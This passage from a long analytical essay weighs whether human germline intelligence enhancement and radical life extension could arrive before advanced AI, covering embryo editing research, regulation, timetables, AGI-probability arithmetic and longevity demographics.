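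In *Methods for strong human germline engineering*, Benson-Tilsen argues that the main obstacle to large gains is giving a cell the epigenetic state it needs to produce a healthy child. He thinks that existing scores are good enough, and that laboratories could learn to make a cell with almost any genome they wanted. Ordinary embryo selection avoids the epigenetic problem because the eggs and sperm mature in the parents' bodies. Iterated selection would face it in every cycle, and small errors could build up over a dozen cycles. Editors would face it when they turned their finished stem cells into eggs, sperm or embryos.

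Cells in a dish also mutate, and laboratory handling can favour harmful mutations. For example, cells that do not stick to their neighbours are easier to separate, but loss of stickiness is associated with cancer. Benson-Tilsen expects frequent genome sequencing to catch most of the damage. He also suggests moving whole chromosomes between cells, which might avoid much of the epigenetic problem, though nobody yet knows how to do this without causing damage. Building a genome from scratch would remove the limit on the number of edits, but the resulting cell would still need the right epigenetic state.

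Benson-Tilsen says he is not a biologist, and his estimates come from simulations of a simplified model, not from real genomes. He is probably right about the order of the obstacles for gains of about 30 points, since many living people score that high and researchers can check the predictions against them. For much larger gains, the scores used to predict intelligence are at least as serious a problem. A clinic can see within months whether a baby is healthy, but would need years to learn whether the score correctly predicted the child's intelligence.

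### Hsu's hundred standard deviations

The physicist Stephen Hsu, who later co-founded an embryo-testing company, has made the boldest estimate of how far genetics could go. Hsu (2014), in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits*, supposes that about 10,000 variants affect intelligence, each by a small and equal amount. People differ because by chance some have more favourable variants than others. In a large number N of such chance events, the SD of the total is roughly √N, so one SD of intelligence corresponds to about

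√10,000 = 100 variants.

On this scale, the mathematician John von Neumann, whom Hsu places at about 6 SD, had about 600 more favourable variants than an average person. Someone with all 10,000 would be about 100 SD above the average. In Nautilus, Hsu translated this as "an IQ of over 1,000". That number is meaningless as a test score, but the argument shows that von Neumann's advantage came from only a small part of the variation that already exists.

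The estimate of 100 SD is too high even on Hsu's own assumptions, because it leaves out how common each variant is. It would be correct if the favourable and unfavourable versions were equally common. Hsu thinks the unfavourable version usually has a frequency of 10 to 20%, and gives an example in which an average person has 1,000 unfavourable variants and someone 3 SD above average has 900. One SD is then about 33 variants, so a person with none would be about 30 SD above average. If only half of the variation in IQ is genetic, that person's IQ would be about 21 SD above average. Either figure is far above the 8.3 SD that Bostrom's threshold requires.

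The number of variants is uncertain too. Hsu estimated it by counting how many more genetic differences separate two people as the gap in their ability widens. The data suggested about 40 more differences per standard deviation of ability, but random fluctuations in the count were between 50 and 100. He treats 10,000 variants as a rough upper limit. The room for improvement is proportional to the square root of the number of variants, so a quarter as many would halve the room for improvement.

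A more serious question is whether the effects of gene variants would keep adding up. Hsu gives a good reason why they seem to do so among living people, even if genes interact. Two unfavourable variants might do extra damage when they occur together, but if each has a frequency of 10%, only about 1% of people will have both. Most differences between people will therefore come from variants acting separately.

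A study of living people could miss interactions that would matter in an engineered genome. In Hsu's example, researchers measure each variant in people who carry about 1,000 unfavourable ones. Removing the first hundred might have the effect the genetic score predicts, but removing the last hundred might have a much smaller effect, because the brain would by then be close to some other limit. The maximum might also depend on skull size or on how fast neurons signal, and researchers would not detect this from a score based on people alive today.

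Hsu's best answer is that breeders have pushed other species far beyond their original range. After more than 100 generations of selection, the oil content of two lines of maize differs by about 32 times the original SD. Wild chickens lay about one egg a month, while farm hens lay almost one a day. These results make it hard to argue that all traits stop responding to selection after a few SD. However, the maize figure is the gap between a line bred for high oil and one bred for low oil, so neither has moved that far from the starting point. Breeders also raise each generation and measure it before choosing the next parents, whereas iterated embryo selection would have to produce a similar amount of change without those measurements.

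Single variants often affect several traits, which geneticists call pleiotropy. The developers of the commercial score looked for harmful side effects across 20 psychological traits in American children and found almost none. Children with higher scores had fewer symptoms of attention disorders and no more autistic symptoms. In the British siblings, higher scores were associated with slightly better health. However, all of these people had ordinary genomes, and a difference that is harmless at one SD could become harmful at ten. Visscher and colleagues note that variants with large effects tend to be rare, which suggests that natural selection has worked against them. They warn that an embryo edited for a very large change might not survive.

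The side effects of removing unfavourable variants therefore depend largely on why those variants exist. If most are slightly damaging mutations that evolution has not yet removed, a person without them might be both cleverer and healthier. Hsu's view that the rarer version usually does harm fits this explanation. If many are trade-offs, removing them would also remove some benefit, since a variant that slightly lowers intelligence might protect against infection or save energy. The favourable pattern in living people supports the first explanation, at least for modest changes. Trade-offs may matter more as the changes get larger, because natural selection has had little chance to act on such extreme combinations.

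Gains of 2 to 4 SD would require the least trust in the scores, because they would put children between the top few per cent and the top one in 30,000, where people already exist. If enough such children were born, abilities that are now very rare would become common, which is the modest version of the scenario. At 8.3 SD there is nobody to check the prediction against. Hsu's argument implies that such a person is possible in principle, but a designer could not use it to identify which of thousands of untried genomes would produce one.

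### Enhancing adults

The case for enhancing adults through somatic gene editing is much weaker. Many variants may matter only while the brain is growing, and no polygenic score distinguishes them from variants that would still have an effect in an adult. The edit would also have to reach a large share of the brain's 86 billion neurons, whereas every neuron inherits an edit made to a single cell before the embryo forms.

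Doctors have edited the genes of adults and children only to treat disease. In one recent case, a team in Philadelphia rewrote a single letter of DNA in a baby's liver cells. Undark reports that such therapies routinely cost millions of dollars per patient. In 2022 a 27-year-old man with muscular dystrophy died from an immune reaction to the virus that carried his treatment. Someone with a fatal disease may reasonably accept that risk, but a healthy adult would be taking it for a gain that nobody has yet shown in anyone. Pearce's biohackers would need hundreds of edits over several rounds, so his fast version of the biological path has much less evidence behind it than the slow one that begins with embryos.

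## How soon it could happen, and whether AI comes first

Enhancing people as embryos would take at least a childhood to produce enhanced adults, and as of late 2026 the methods that promise large gains are still in the laboratory. The United States, Britain and China also all stop clinics from starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Weaker enhancement is further along. The first child known to have come from an embryo chosen by polygenic score was born in 2020 and will turn 20 in 2040, but choosing among a handful of embryos adds only a few IQ points.

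### What laboratories can do in late 2026

Iterated selection needs human eggs and sperm grown in a dish. Biologists have bred fertile mice from eggs grown from stem cells, but nobody has produced a child this way. In 2025 a team at Oregon Health & Science University tried a shortcut, moving the nuclei of skin cells into donated eggs. They made 82 eggs that sperm could fertilise. About 9% of these developed into six-day-old embryos, which had abnormal chromosomes. Katsuhiko Hayashi, who helped to make the first mice from laboratory-grown eggs, guessed that year that human versions were about seven years away.

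Artificial wombs are less advanced. In 2017 researchers in Philadelphia kept premature lambs alive in bags of fluid for up to four weeks, but the lambs had already spent most of the pregnancy inside a ewe. Other researchers have grown mouse embryos outside the body for about six days in the middle of the 20-day gestation.

Columbia University's *Study Shows Limits of “Precise” Gene Editing in Human Embryos* describes the newest editing results, from Dieter Egli's laboratory in New York. Egli's team used base editors, which rewrite one letter of DNA without cutting both strands, on single-cell embryos. They targeted three genes, one linked to cholesterol and two to haemoglobin, and watched the embryos for six or seven days. In some experiments every cell carried the intended change. But the editors also deleted large pieces of chromosomes, though less often than ordinary CRISPR does, and made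 other changes that varied from cell to cell. High doses of some editors stopped the embryos from developing.

Egli concludes that nobody can yet edit embryos safely enough to make a child. When the work first appeared as a preprint, the biomedical engineer Krishanu Saha told Scientific American that it was not a breakthrough and did not show that editing was ready for clinics. He also questioned whether the research was aimed at treating patients, partly because the embryos had no disease mutation to correct. Egli's method is even further from being ready for enhancement, because a gain of 125 IQ points would take hundreds of useful edits and Egli's team had trouble editing single letters in three genes.

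### Companies that want to edit embryos

Several American companies formed around 2025 to turn this research into a service. Two of them, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio, closed within about a year because of money problems and internal conflict, according to a WIRED article republished by the Center for Genetics and Society. Cathy Tie, who co-founded Manhattan Genomics, had told NPR that she wanted to do the work "in the light" (Michigan Public, 2025).

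Tie started again in March 2026 with Origin Genomics, a New York company. At launch, the company said it would limit its research to severe inherited diseases and work under an ethics board, only in the United States. It also hopes to offer mitochondrial replacement, which gives an embryo healthy mitochondria from a donor's egg, if American law changes to allow it. By September the company was testing its technology on cells. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) describes the company's aim as showing that the benefits outweigh the risks.

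Preventive, a rival in California, has raised about $30 million from investors including OpenAI's Sam Altman. That is a small sum for a programme that has to breed monkeys and follow children for years. The company has promised not to begin human trials until it has established safety. Business Standard (2025) reports that the company is considering the United Arab Emirates because of the American ban.

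The medical market is small too. Couples who carry a disease gene can nearly always produce some healthy embryos, so they can select one instead of editing. Undark cites an analysis of 19 single-gene disorders which found that fewer than a dozen American births a year come from couples who cannot produce a healthy embryo. Max Berry, a co-founder of another start-up, Nucleostream, told a 2025 meeting in Berkeley that editing embryos is only useful for enhancement. Most of his competitors talk only about disease. If Berry is right about demand, they will have to persuade regulators to allow editing for the sake of very few patients.

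IVG has a much better medical case than extensive editing. Women who have lost their eggs to age or cancer treatment would want it, as would same-sex couples who hope for a child related to both of them. It will probably reach clinics first, and parents who want more intelligent children could then use it to choose among far more embryos.

### Laws and proposed moratoriums

In the United States the main barrier is a budget clause that has been in force since the end of 2015. Viterbi Conversations in Ethics' *Build-A-Baby* explains that the clause stops the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from reviewing any trial that would start a pregnancy with a deliberately edited embryo. Congress has to renew the clause every year, so supporters of editing would only need to keep it out of one spending bill. Some observers told NPR that the Trump administration might support a change, since it favours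 deregulation and IVF. The Broad Institute, which licenses the main base and prime editing methods, also bars its licensees from using them to modify the human germline, though most of those patents should expire by about 2040.

British law allows researchers to edit human embryos but bans clinics from implanting them. The fertility regulator authorised a team at the Francis Crick Institute to edit embryos in 2016, as Fortune (2016) reported, but researchers must destroy such embryos within 14 days. Parliament made an exception to the implantation ban for mitochondrial replacement in 2015.

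China tightened its law after the scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited as embryos. A court later sentenced him to three years in prison, and since 2021 the criminal code has made implanting an edited embryo an offence, with up to seven years in prison for serious cases. Rules elsewhere may be looser. South Africa's research ethics council issued guidelines on heritable editing in 2024, withdrew them in 2025 after scientists, lawyers and patient advocates objected, and began a public consultation in October 2026. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) describes a debate over whether to allow heritable editing at all.

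In May 2025 three international cell and gene therapy organisations called for a ten-year moratorium on using gene editing to make children. The bioethicists Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson have since argued in JAMA for shared standards backed by credible international oversight, according to *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026). The moratorium would do little to delay enhancement, because it would end before anyone could responsibly start. A permanent ban on making children this way, or a ban on the laboratory work, would delay it much more.

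### What testing would take

The Stanford law professor Hank Greely expects developers to begin with embryos in dishes. In KTVU's *Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies*, he says he would want to see "a whole bunch" of healthy macaques before anyone tried to make a baby. A macaque pregnancy lasts about five and a half months and the young take about four years to mature, so following one generation to adulthood and checking its offspring would take most of a decade.

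Results in animals can also mislead. A team led by the University of Cambridge used base editing to disable the gene NANOG in human embryos. In mice, losing NANOG damages both the cells that form the body and those that form the yolk sac, but in the human embryos it mainly affected the cells that form the body. Monkeys are closer to people than mice are, but monkey trials could not show whether an edited child would do well at school or develop schizophrenia as a young adult.

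Trials in children would have to be large. If doctors follow n children and none of them suffers a particular harm, the true rate of that harm could still be as high as about

3 / n

with 95% confidence. To rule out a harm that strikes one child in a hundred, they would need about 300 children. Twelve eligible American births a year would supply them in 25 years. A company could recruit faster in sub-Saharan Africa, where Undark reports that there may be thousands of couples whose embryos would all have sickle-cell disease, or it could persuade regulators to accept parents with other options. IVG trials would have no such shortage of volunteers.

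The table gives a rough timetable for strong enhancement through IVG and repeated selection. It uses Hayashi's guess for the first step and assumes that each step succeeds on the first attempt.

| Step | Years | Finished by about |
|---|---|---|
| Grow human eggs and sperm that seem healthy | 7 | 2033 |
| Breed monkeys the same way and follow them to adulthood | 7 | 2040 |
| Follow the first children to school age | 7 | 2047 |
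| Run larger trials, win approval and build clinics | 9 | 2056 |
| Wait for the first large cohort to grow up | 20 | 2076 |

Some of these steps could overlap, which might save several years. A government that didn't care about safety could skip the trials in monkeys and children, and might have its first enhanced adults in the mid-2050s. But medicine often takes longer than the times in the table. Britain legalised mitochondrial replacement in 2015, and ten years later doctors in Newcastle reported the first eight babies born through it.

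### Beren's dates and budget

Beren reaches a similar timetable with a shorter argument. Beren estimates that wide use is 15 to 30 years away, that the children will then need at least 20 years to grow up, and that solving large problems such as ageing will take some years more. Beren puts the total at 40 to 50 years "even at full steam ahead", or about 2065 to 2075. The upper figure is too low on Beren's own assumptions, because 30 years plus 20 years is already 50, which leaves no time for the last step.

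Fifteen years to wide use would also be very fast. The first IVF baby was born in 1978, and 45 years later, in 2023, IVF accounted for 2.6% of American births, or about 96,000 children. The comparison is imperfect because most couples can conceive without IVF, and parents might be more interested in a method that promised a healthier and smarter child. But they would still need a reason to give up natural conception, which is easier.

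Beren's cost example, a trillion dollars a year for 10 million children at $100,000 each, depends on several doubtful assumptions. Most of the $100,000 is today's fee for surrogacy, so without artificial wombs the programme would need 10 million surrogates a year, nearly three times the number of women who give birth annually in the United States. No one knows what the price would be with artificial wombs. The genetic work might cost relatively little. Before he co-founded Preventive, Lucas Harrington estimated that editing an embryo could cost as little as a few thousand dollars, although he was referring to correcting a disease, not making hundreds of changes.

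The example also leaves out bringing up the children. A middle-income American family spends roughly $300,000 to raise a child to 17. If the sponsor paid this for 10 million children a year, the bill would eventually grow by

10,000,000 × $300,000 = $3 trillion a year

and the whole programme would cost $4 trillion. A trillion dollars would pay for only 2.5 million children. Parents could cover the cost themselves, but then the sponsor would have to find millions of willing families every year.

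Beren compares this budget with spending on data centres, but a company can rent out a new data centre within months. An investor who wanted a 10% annual return on $100,000 spent at a child's birth would need about $670,000 back after 20 years, and the grown child would have no obligation to pay it. Governments are therefore more likely than investors to fund this, but they rarely plan 20 years ahead.

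### From the first births to half the workforce

Even wide use would take most of a lifetime to change the workforce. Suppose that half of all children born from 2050 onward are enhanced, that the number of births stays constant, and that everyone works from 20 to 65. The first enhanced workers start in 2070. In a later year t, up to 2115, their share of the workforce is

½ × (t − 2070) / 45

which comes to 11% in 2080, 22% in 2090 and 33% in 2100. It reaches 50% only in 2115, when the last worker born before 2050 retires. If every child from 2050 were enhanced, enhanced people would become a majority of workers in about 2093.

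These figures are generous, since half of all births is about 19 times IVF's current share in the United States. Parents might also put off having children until the methods improve. A commenter on one of Benson-Tilsen's posts suggested that couples would fear that children born a few years later would outcompete their own. Benson-Tilsen replied that couples would wait only while the methods were improving quickly, and that safety would soon limit how far anyone pushed them.

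Science could change much earlier than the workforce as a whole. About 130 million children are born each year. If one in a hundred were strongly enhanced from 2050, there would be about 13 million enhanced adults under 30 by 2080. By comparison, the world had about 9 million full-time researchers in 2018. Most of the enhanced adults would do other work, but a tenth of them would be enough to transform mathematics or biology. Institutions that promote people by seniority would change last, because someone born in 2050 would not turn 60 until 2110, and longer lives would slow turnover further.

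### The pace of AI

AI already has some of the abilities that enhancement is supposed to deliver. As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. It also settles famous open problems. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, 2026) describes how an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, with a computer-checked proof of the main result. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, LessWrong, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results, which is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

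Progress on reasoning tests is as fast. When the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) released *ARC-AGI-3* in March, people could solve all of its puzzles and the best models scored under 1%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes the foundation's November result for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 100% with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. The 100% score came about eight months after the test's release, which is less time than a pregnancy takes.

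AI has come first in mathematics, though not yet everywhere, because robots still cannot do most physical work and models still need people to direct much of their research. But an enhanced cohort that starts work in 2076 would have to catch up with 50 more years of AI development, and in just the last two years most researchers have changed their minds about what machines can do.

### Benson-Tilsen's reply

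Benson-Tilsen's *FAQ* (2026) addresses the objection that AI will arrive too soon for enhanced children to matter. He concedes much of it, writing that germline enhancement is "almost totally useless" if AGI, by which he means AI smarter than humans, comes within 15 years. He doubts that AGI exists yet.

He thinks no one should be very confident of such a short wait, for example by giving it a probability above 80%. In his view, current models do well mainly where people have left many examples to copy, and they still need far more data than a person does to learn something new. He thinks they have copied the results of human thinking without acquiring much of the ability that produced them. He also expects AI coding to do little for the most important research, because a shortage of code is not what limits it.

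This argument has become harder to defend. There was no existing solution to the four-dimensional Poincaré problem for a model to copy. djbinder also found no support for the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. Counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems, and a quarter of human results over the past decade. Benson-Tilsen can answer that mathematics is a special case because a computer can check the work, which lets developers train a model on millions of attempts. He is right that success in mathematics does not prove a model could run a company or invent a new science, but it does make a wait of several decades look less likely.

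His better argument does not need AI to be slow. Suppose that there is a constant chance h each year that someone builds AGI. The chance that nobody has built it after T years is

(1 − h)ᵀ

and enhancement can help only in that case. If enhanced people made the world safe after 40 years instead of 50, the benefit would be the chance that AGI would otherwise have arrived in between. Benson-Tilsen works this out for annual chances of 5% and 10%, and the table adds others.

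| Annual chance of AGI | No AGI after 40 years | No AGI after 50 years | Benefit of being ten years sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 67% | 61% | 6 points |
| 2% | 45% | 36% | 8 points |
| 5% | 13% | 8% | 5 points |
| 10% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1 point |
| 20% | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.01 points |

The last column is an upper limit, because it assumes that AGI kills everyone and that enhanced people would certainly prevent this. Even so, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be an enormous benefit. Benson-Tilsen adds that very few people work on enhancement, so one more person should make a larger difference there than in AI safety, which already has thousands. This is a sensible argument for funding the research, but the same table makes the biological path look unlikely to come first. If the chance of AI arriving is 5% a year, the odds are about twelve to one that it arrives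 within 50 years. The odds are even only if the annual chance is about 1.4%.

A pause in AI development would improve the odds that biological enhancement comes first. Benson-Tilsen thinks that a year's progress on enhancement is worth as much as a year added to a pause, and that a pause is wasted if nobody uses it to find a lasting solution. But the pauses so far have been very short. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes one that lasted from 20 September to 1 October. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project estimated that this delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days. The biological path needs every country with large data centres to pause for about 50 years.

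Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, and Benson-Tilsen says he would probably join a well-funded project to do it. Without such a project, he doubts that it would be faster. Researchers can study living people to learn which genes are associated with intelligence, but they have no comparable data on how drugs, implants or cell transplants affect healthy brains. Testing a treatment on one volunteer would take perhaps a year and produce a single result, and any improvement might come from practice at the tests. Animal trials could show whether a treatment was safe but not whether it would make a person smarter. He expects decades of experiments, most of them done one after another.

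### Whether AI could speed up the biology

AI might shorten the timetable. It can already search genetic databases, design editing tools and suggest which experiments to run. CNN (2026), in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, reports that about 950 AI agents found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR in a 21-hour search. Much work remained after the search, because a month later nobody knew what the system did. A researcher who had studied at the University of Copenhagen also said that a team there had already made essentially the same finding.

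Scientists report a similar shift in their own work. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that speeding up the early stages of research moves the bottleneck to later ones, such as testing and checking.

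This would hold enhancement back more than most fields. In the timetable above, 34 of the 50 years are spent waiting for monkeys, trial children and the first large cohort to grow up. If AI cut the laboratory work from seven years to one and the approvals and clinics from nine years to four, the first large cohort would still not reach adulthood until 2065. If AI cut both to nothing, the date would be 2060. Simulations might eventually replace some of the trials, but nobody can check a simulation of an enhanced life until someone has lived such a life. Beren thinks very gifted children might start serious work a few years early, which would help only a little.

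AI can also help the biological path only up to a point, because a model of the brain good enough to predict how a new genome would shape a mind could probably also be used to build that mind in software. Beren similarly argues that enough progress in neuroscience would lead to uploading or to AI based on the brain, and concludes that enhancement comes first only in a surprisingly narrow range of futures. In one of these, a ban freezes AI near its present level but lets biologists keep using it. They would then have better tools than any earlier generation of scientists, but would still have to wait for the enhanced children to grow up.

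## What very long lives would require and change

People in this scenario live for centuries, so medicine would have to stop ageing or keep repairing the damage it does. Curing diseases one at a time would add only a few years to the average life. If ageing were controlled, people could keep their offices, fortunes and university chairs for far longer than a few decades, and there could be far fewer births without the population shrinking. Both changes would slow the replacement of people born before enhancement.

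### The arithmetic of a 500-year life

If someone's chance of dying each year is h, and it never changes, they will live on average for another

1 / h

years, just as it takes six throws of a die on average to get a six. A life expectancy of 500 years therefore requires a risk of 1 in 500, or 0.2% a year.

Many people already have a risk of death that low. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) gives provisional American death rates for 2025. The last column of this table shows how long people would live on average if their risk stopped rising.

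| Age | Deaths per 100,000 in 2025 | Average years left if the risk never rose |
|---|---|---|
| 5–14 | 14 | 7,100 |
| 15–24 | 62 | 1,600 |
| 25–34 | 111 | 900 |
| 35–44 | 204 | 490 |
| 55–64 | 844 | 120 |
| 75–84 | 4,087 | 24 |

Keeping everyone's risk of death at its level at about age 40 would almost be enough for very long lives. Accidents would not rule such lives out. Accidents and suicide killed about 233,000 of some 342 million Americans in 2025, or 0.07%, and at that rate, if nothing else killed people, they would live nearly 1,500 years on average.

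Individual lifespans would vary enormously. If the annual risk of death stayed at 0.2% from birth, almost 10% of people would die before 50, compared with 6% at 2024 US death rates (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026, *United States Life Tables, 2024*). But about one person in seven would live past 1,000.

In reality the risk keeps rising. The actuary Benjamin Gompertz observed in 1825 that adult death rates grow exponentially with age t:

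m(t) = α × e^(βt)

For American men in 2010–2019, *A unifying theory of aging and mortality* gives an α of about 0.000058 and a β of about 0.085. The risk then doubles every

ln 2 / 0.085 ≈ 8.2 years.

Suppose a drug halved the risk of death at every age. A 70-year-old would have the risk that a 62-year-old has now, and everyone would gain about eight years. To raise the average lifespan from 79 to 500 years this way, medicine would have to halve the risk about 51 times, dividing it by more than two quadrillion.

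Slowing the rise in the risk of death works much better. With the same α, an average of 500 years requires β to fall to about 0.009, so that the risk doubles every 77 years. People would then age at about a ninth of the present speed. In practice β would have to fall a little further, because the formula leaves out many of the accidents that kill young adults.

The doubling also explains why curing particular diseases adds so little to life expectancy. A person cured of cancer at 80 still has an 80-year-old's heart, lungs and immune system. Hayflick (2002) estimated that ending cardiovascular disease, stroke and cancer together would add about 15 years.

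Death rates seem to rise more slowly after about 80, and some demographers think they eventually level off. Gavrilov and Gavrilova (2019) dispute this in *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors*. The dispute hardly matters here, because Americans who reach 100 live only another 2.2 years on average, and a death rate that levelled off there would still be more than 200 times too high for very long lives.

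### What demographers expect

The demographer S. Jay Olshansky and three colleagues argued in 2024 that radical life extension is implausible this century. By "radical" they meant only that life expectancy would keep rising by about 0.3 years a year. According to *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, their data came from Hong Kong, the United States and the eight countries where people live longest. Gains in these places have slowed since 1990, and on average 5.1% of girls and 1.8% of boys born there now would reach 100. A life expectancy of 110 would require doctors to cure or eliminate most major causes of death.

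Other demographers have since found the same slowdown by following people born in the same year. Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, used six forecasting methods on 23 rich countries. For people born between 1900 and 1938, life expectancy in the leading country rose by 0.46 years with each successive birth year. At that pace, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. The forecasts for people born from 1939 to 2000 show a rise of only 0.22 to 0.29 years, so no birth year in that range would reach an average of 100. More than half of the slowdown comes from deaths under age five, which are now so rare that reducing them further would add little to life expectancy.

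In *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026) studied life expectancy in 450 regions of Western Europe from 1992 to 2019. Average gains fell sharply after 2005, but in the region with the longest lives they held fairly steady, at roughly 2.5 months a year for men and 1.5 for women. This suggests that life expectancy is not close to a hard limit. Even so, at 2.5 months a year, it would take about 2,000 years to rise from 83 to 500 years.

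The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey complained that Olshansky's team gave no basis for calling a breakthrough against ageing implausible. He agrees that without such a breakthrough, people will gain at most another decade or so. Olshansky's team accept that medicine could pass the limits they describe. In 2000 Olshansky bet against the biologist Steven Austad, who thinks someone born by then will live to 150. Both agreed that Austad could win only if researchers learned to treat ageing itself. The demographic evidence therefore rules out reaching 500 through better versions of present medicine, but it does not show whether a new kind of medicine will work.

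### Whether ageing can be slowed

Biology allows very long lives. *Hacking Aging* points out that no natural law makes the risk of death rise exponentially with age, and that in some species it stays flat or even falls. A 2018 analysis of more than 3,000 naked mole-rats found that their risk of death did not rise with age. They can live past 30, about ten times as long as a mouse of similar size. Greenland sharks can live for at least 272 years. But these animals evolved over millions of years, and nobody knows how to give an existing human their resistance to ageing.

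Experiments have extended life most in simple animals. In 1993 Cynthia Kenyon's team doubled the lifespan of a worm by changing one gene. Gains in mice have been smaller. In 2025 researchers in Germany reported that two cancer drugs, rapamycin and trametinib, together lengthened mouse lives by about 30%. The same percentage increase would raise the average American lifespan from 79 years to about 103. But a treatment that helps mice, which usually die of cancer within three years, may do less for humans, who already live much longer.

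There is less evidence in humans. The PEARL trial, published in 2025, gave 114 healthy adults rapamycin or a placebo for 48 weeks. The drug did not reduce abdominal fat, the main goal, but women on the higher dose gained some muscle and reported less pain. No trial has yet shown that any drug slows ageing in people.

Partial cellular reprogramming is a more ambitious approach. Shinya Yamanaka won a Nobel Prize for showing that four genes can return an adult cell to an embryo-like state. A fully reprogrammed cell loses its specialised identity and may form a tumour, so researchers now switch on some of these genes for a short time, hoping to make the cell younger without changing its type. In 2024 the company Rejuvenate Bio reported a test on mice that were already 124 weeks old. Treated mice typically lived another 18.5 weeks and untreated ones about 9. The treatment roughly doubled the time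 they had left, which lengthened their total lifespan by only about 7%.

The first human trial began in 2026. In April, according to National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026), a doctor in California injected a treatment called ER-100 into the eye of a man in his early seventies with advanced glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. The injection carries three of Yamanaka's genes into the eye, where an antibiotic switches them on for eight weeks. *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People* (Park, 2026) reports that the treatment appeared safe in the first three patients and that two showed early signs of better vision. According to Life Biosciences' *Pipeline*, each of those two improved by more than four decibels at 28% or more of the points in a standard visual field test. The company has since tripled the dose.

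This is encouraging, but patients' scores on such tests vary from one visit to the next, and the trial has no untreated group for comparison. An eye is also small and fairly isolated from the rest of the body. Ledford (2026) reports in *World-first* that the company is not trying to rejuvenate a whole person. To do that, doctors would have to reach nearly every organ without causing a tumour in any of them.

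The brain would be the hardest organ to preserve. Surgeons might replace an old heart or liver, but not the brain, because that would replace the person. On the biological path, the same neurons would have to work for centuries, or new ones would have to take over gradually without disturbing memory and character. Nobody has shown that reprogramming a human neuron leaves its connections intact.

Partial success might still be enough, as de Grey (2004) argues in *Escape Velocity*. A treatment that gave people 20 more healthy years would let them wait for a better one, which would carry them to the next. Under the Gompertz formula, a person's risk of death rises by about 8.5% a year with age, so to keep it constant, medicine would have to cut the death rate at every age by about 8% a year, indefinitely. American death rates fell by 4.6% in 2025, an unusually good year. Someone who was 80 when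 this progress began would keep an 80-year-old's risk and live only 24 more years on average, so older people would need rejuvenation to live much longer than that.

Early tests of a treatment that stopped ageing would be quick. Among people in their late sixties, the treated group should have about half the death rate of the untreated group after eight years. But nobody could know whether their risk of death would still be flat at age 150 until someone had lived that long.

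### How many people there would be

Suppose that nobody ever dies and that each woman has f children, half of them girls. Each generation is then f/2 times the size of the one before. If the founding generation has N people, the population approaches

N × (1 + f/2 + (f/2)² + …) = N / (1 − f/2)

With one child per woman, the population levels off at twice the size of the founding generation, and with 1.5 it levels off at four times. With two, it grows without limit, but each new generation adds only as many people as the founding one had. With more than two, it grows exponentially.

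Leonid Gavrilov and Natalia Gavrilova simulated less extreme scenarios for Sweden, which had 9 million people in 2005. *Overcoming Population Arguments to Living Longer*, by More, reports their results. Without any new treatment, the population falls by a third over a century. If ageing stops at 60, the population grows by only 22%, even though half of men live past 134 and half of women past 180. If people start to grow younger at 40, until their risk of dying matches that of a ten-year-old, it grows by 47%. If only a tenth of people accept treatment, it still falls by 28%.

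The 22% rise understates the effect of stopping ageing, because Sweden's population would otherwise shrink. After a century, Sweden would have 11 million people, nearly twice the 6 million it would have had if people kept ageing. The full effect would take more than a century to appear, since almost everyone who had stopped ageing would still have decades to live.

Max More, who advocates much longer lives, argues that population growth depends on how many children people have and hardly at all on how long they live. He is right if people keep having the same number of children, but longer lives could change that number. If doctors could also prevent menopause, a woman would have centuries to have children, and even one per century would give her well over two.

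Olshansky pointed out in 2002 that even if death stopped, the United States population would grow more slowly than it did during the post-war baby boom, provided the birth rate stayed at 15 per 1,000. But the baby boom lasted less than 20 years, and growth of 1.5% a year, if it continued, would double the population every 46 years. A constant birth rate also means that people keep having children for as long as they live.

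For a world where people do eventually die, there is a simpler rule. A steady population equals the number of births per year times life expectancy. At 500 years, the present 130 million births a year would eventually produce

130 million × 500 = 65 billion people.

To keep its population at 8 billion, the world could have only 16 million births a year, about an eighth of the present number. In the first decades, while billions of people were still of ordinary childbearing age, women would have to average about a quarter of a child each.

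Governments have done little to prepare for very long lives. According to the abstract of a simulation in Fight Aging!'s *A Demographic Model of a World with Negligible Senescence* (2015), official forecasts allow for at most ten extra years of life.

### Offices and fortunes

In a steady population with a constant risk h, the share of people older than a is

e^(−ha)

If everyone had a 0.2% risk of dying each year and births matched deaths, 88% of people would be over 65 and only 4% would be under 20, compared with about a third of the world's population today. The average age would be 500. *Population aging and endogenous economic growth* shows that when the risk of death is the same at every age, the mix of ages depends only on the birth rate.

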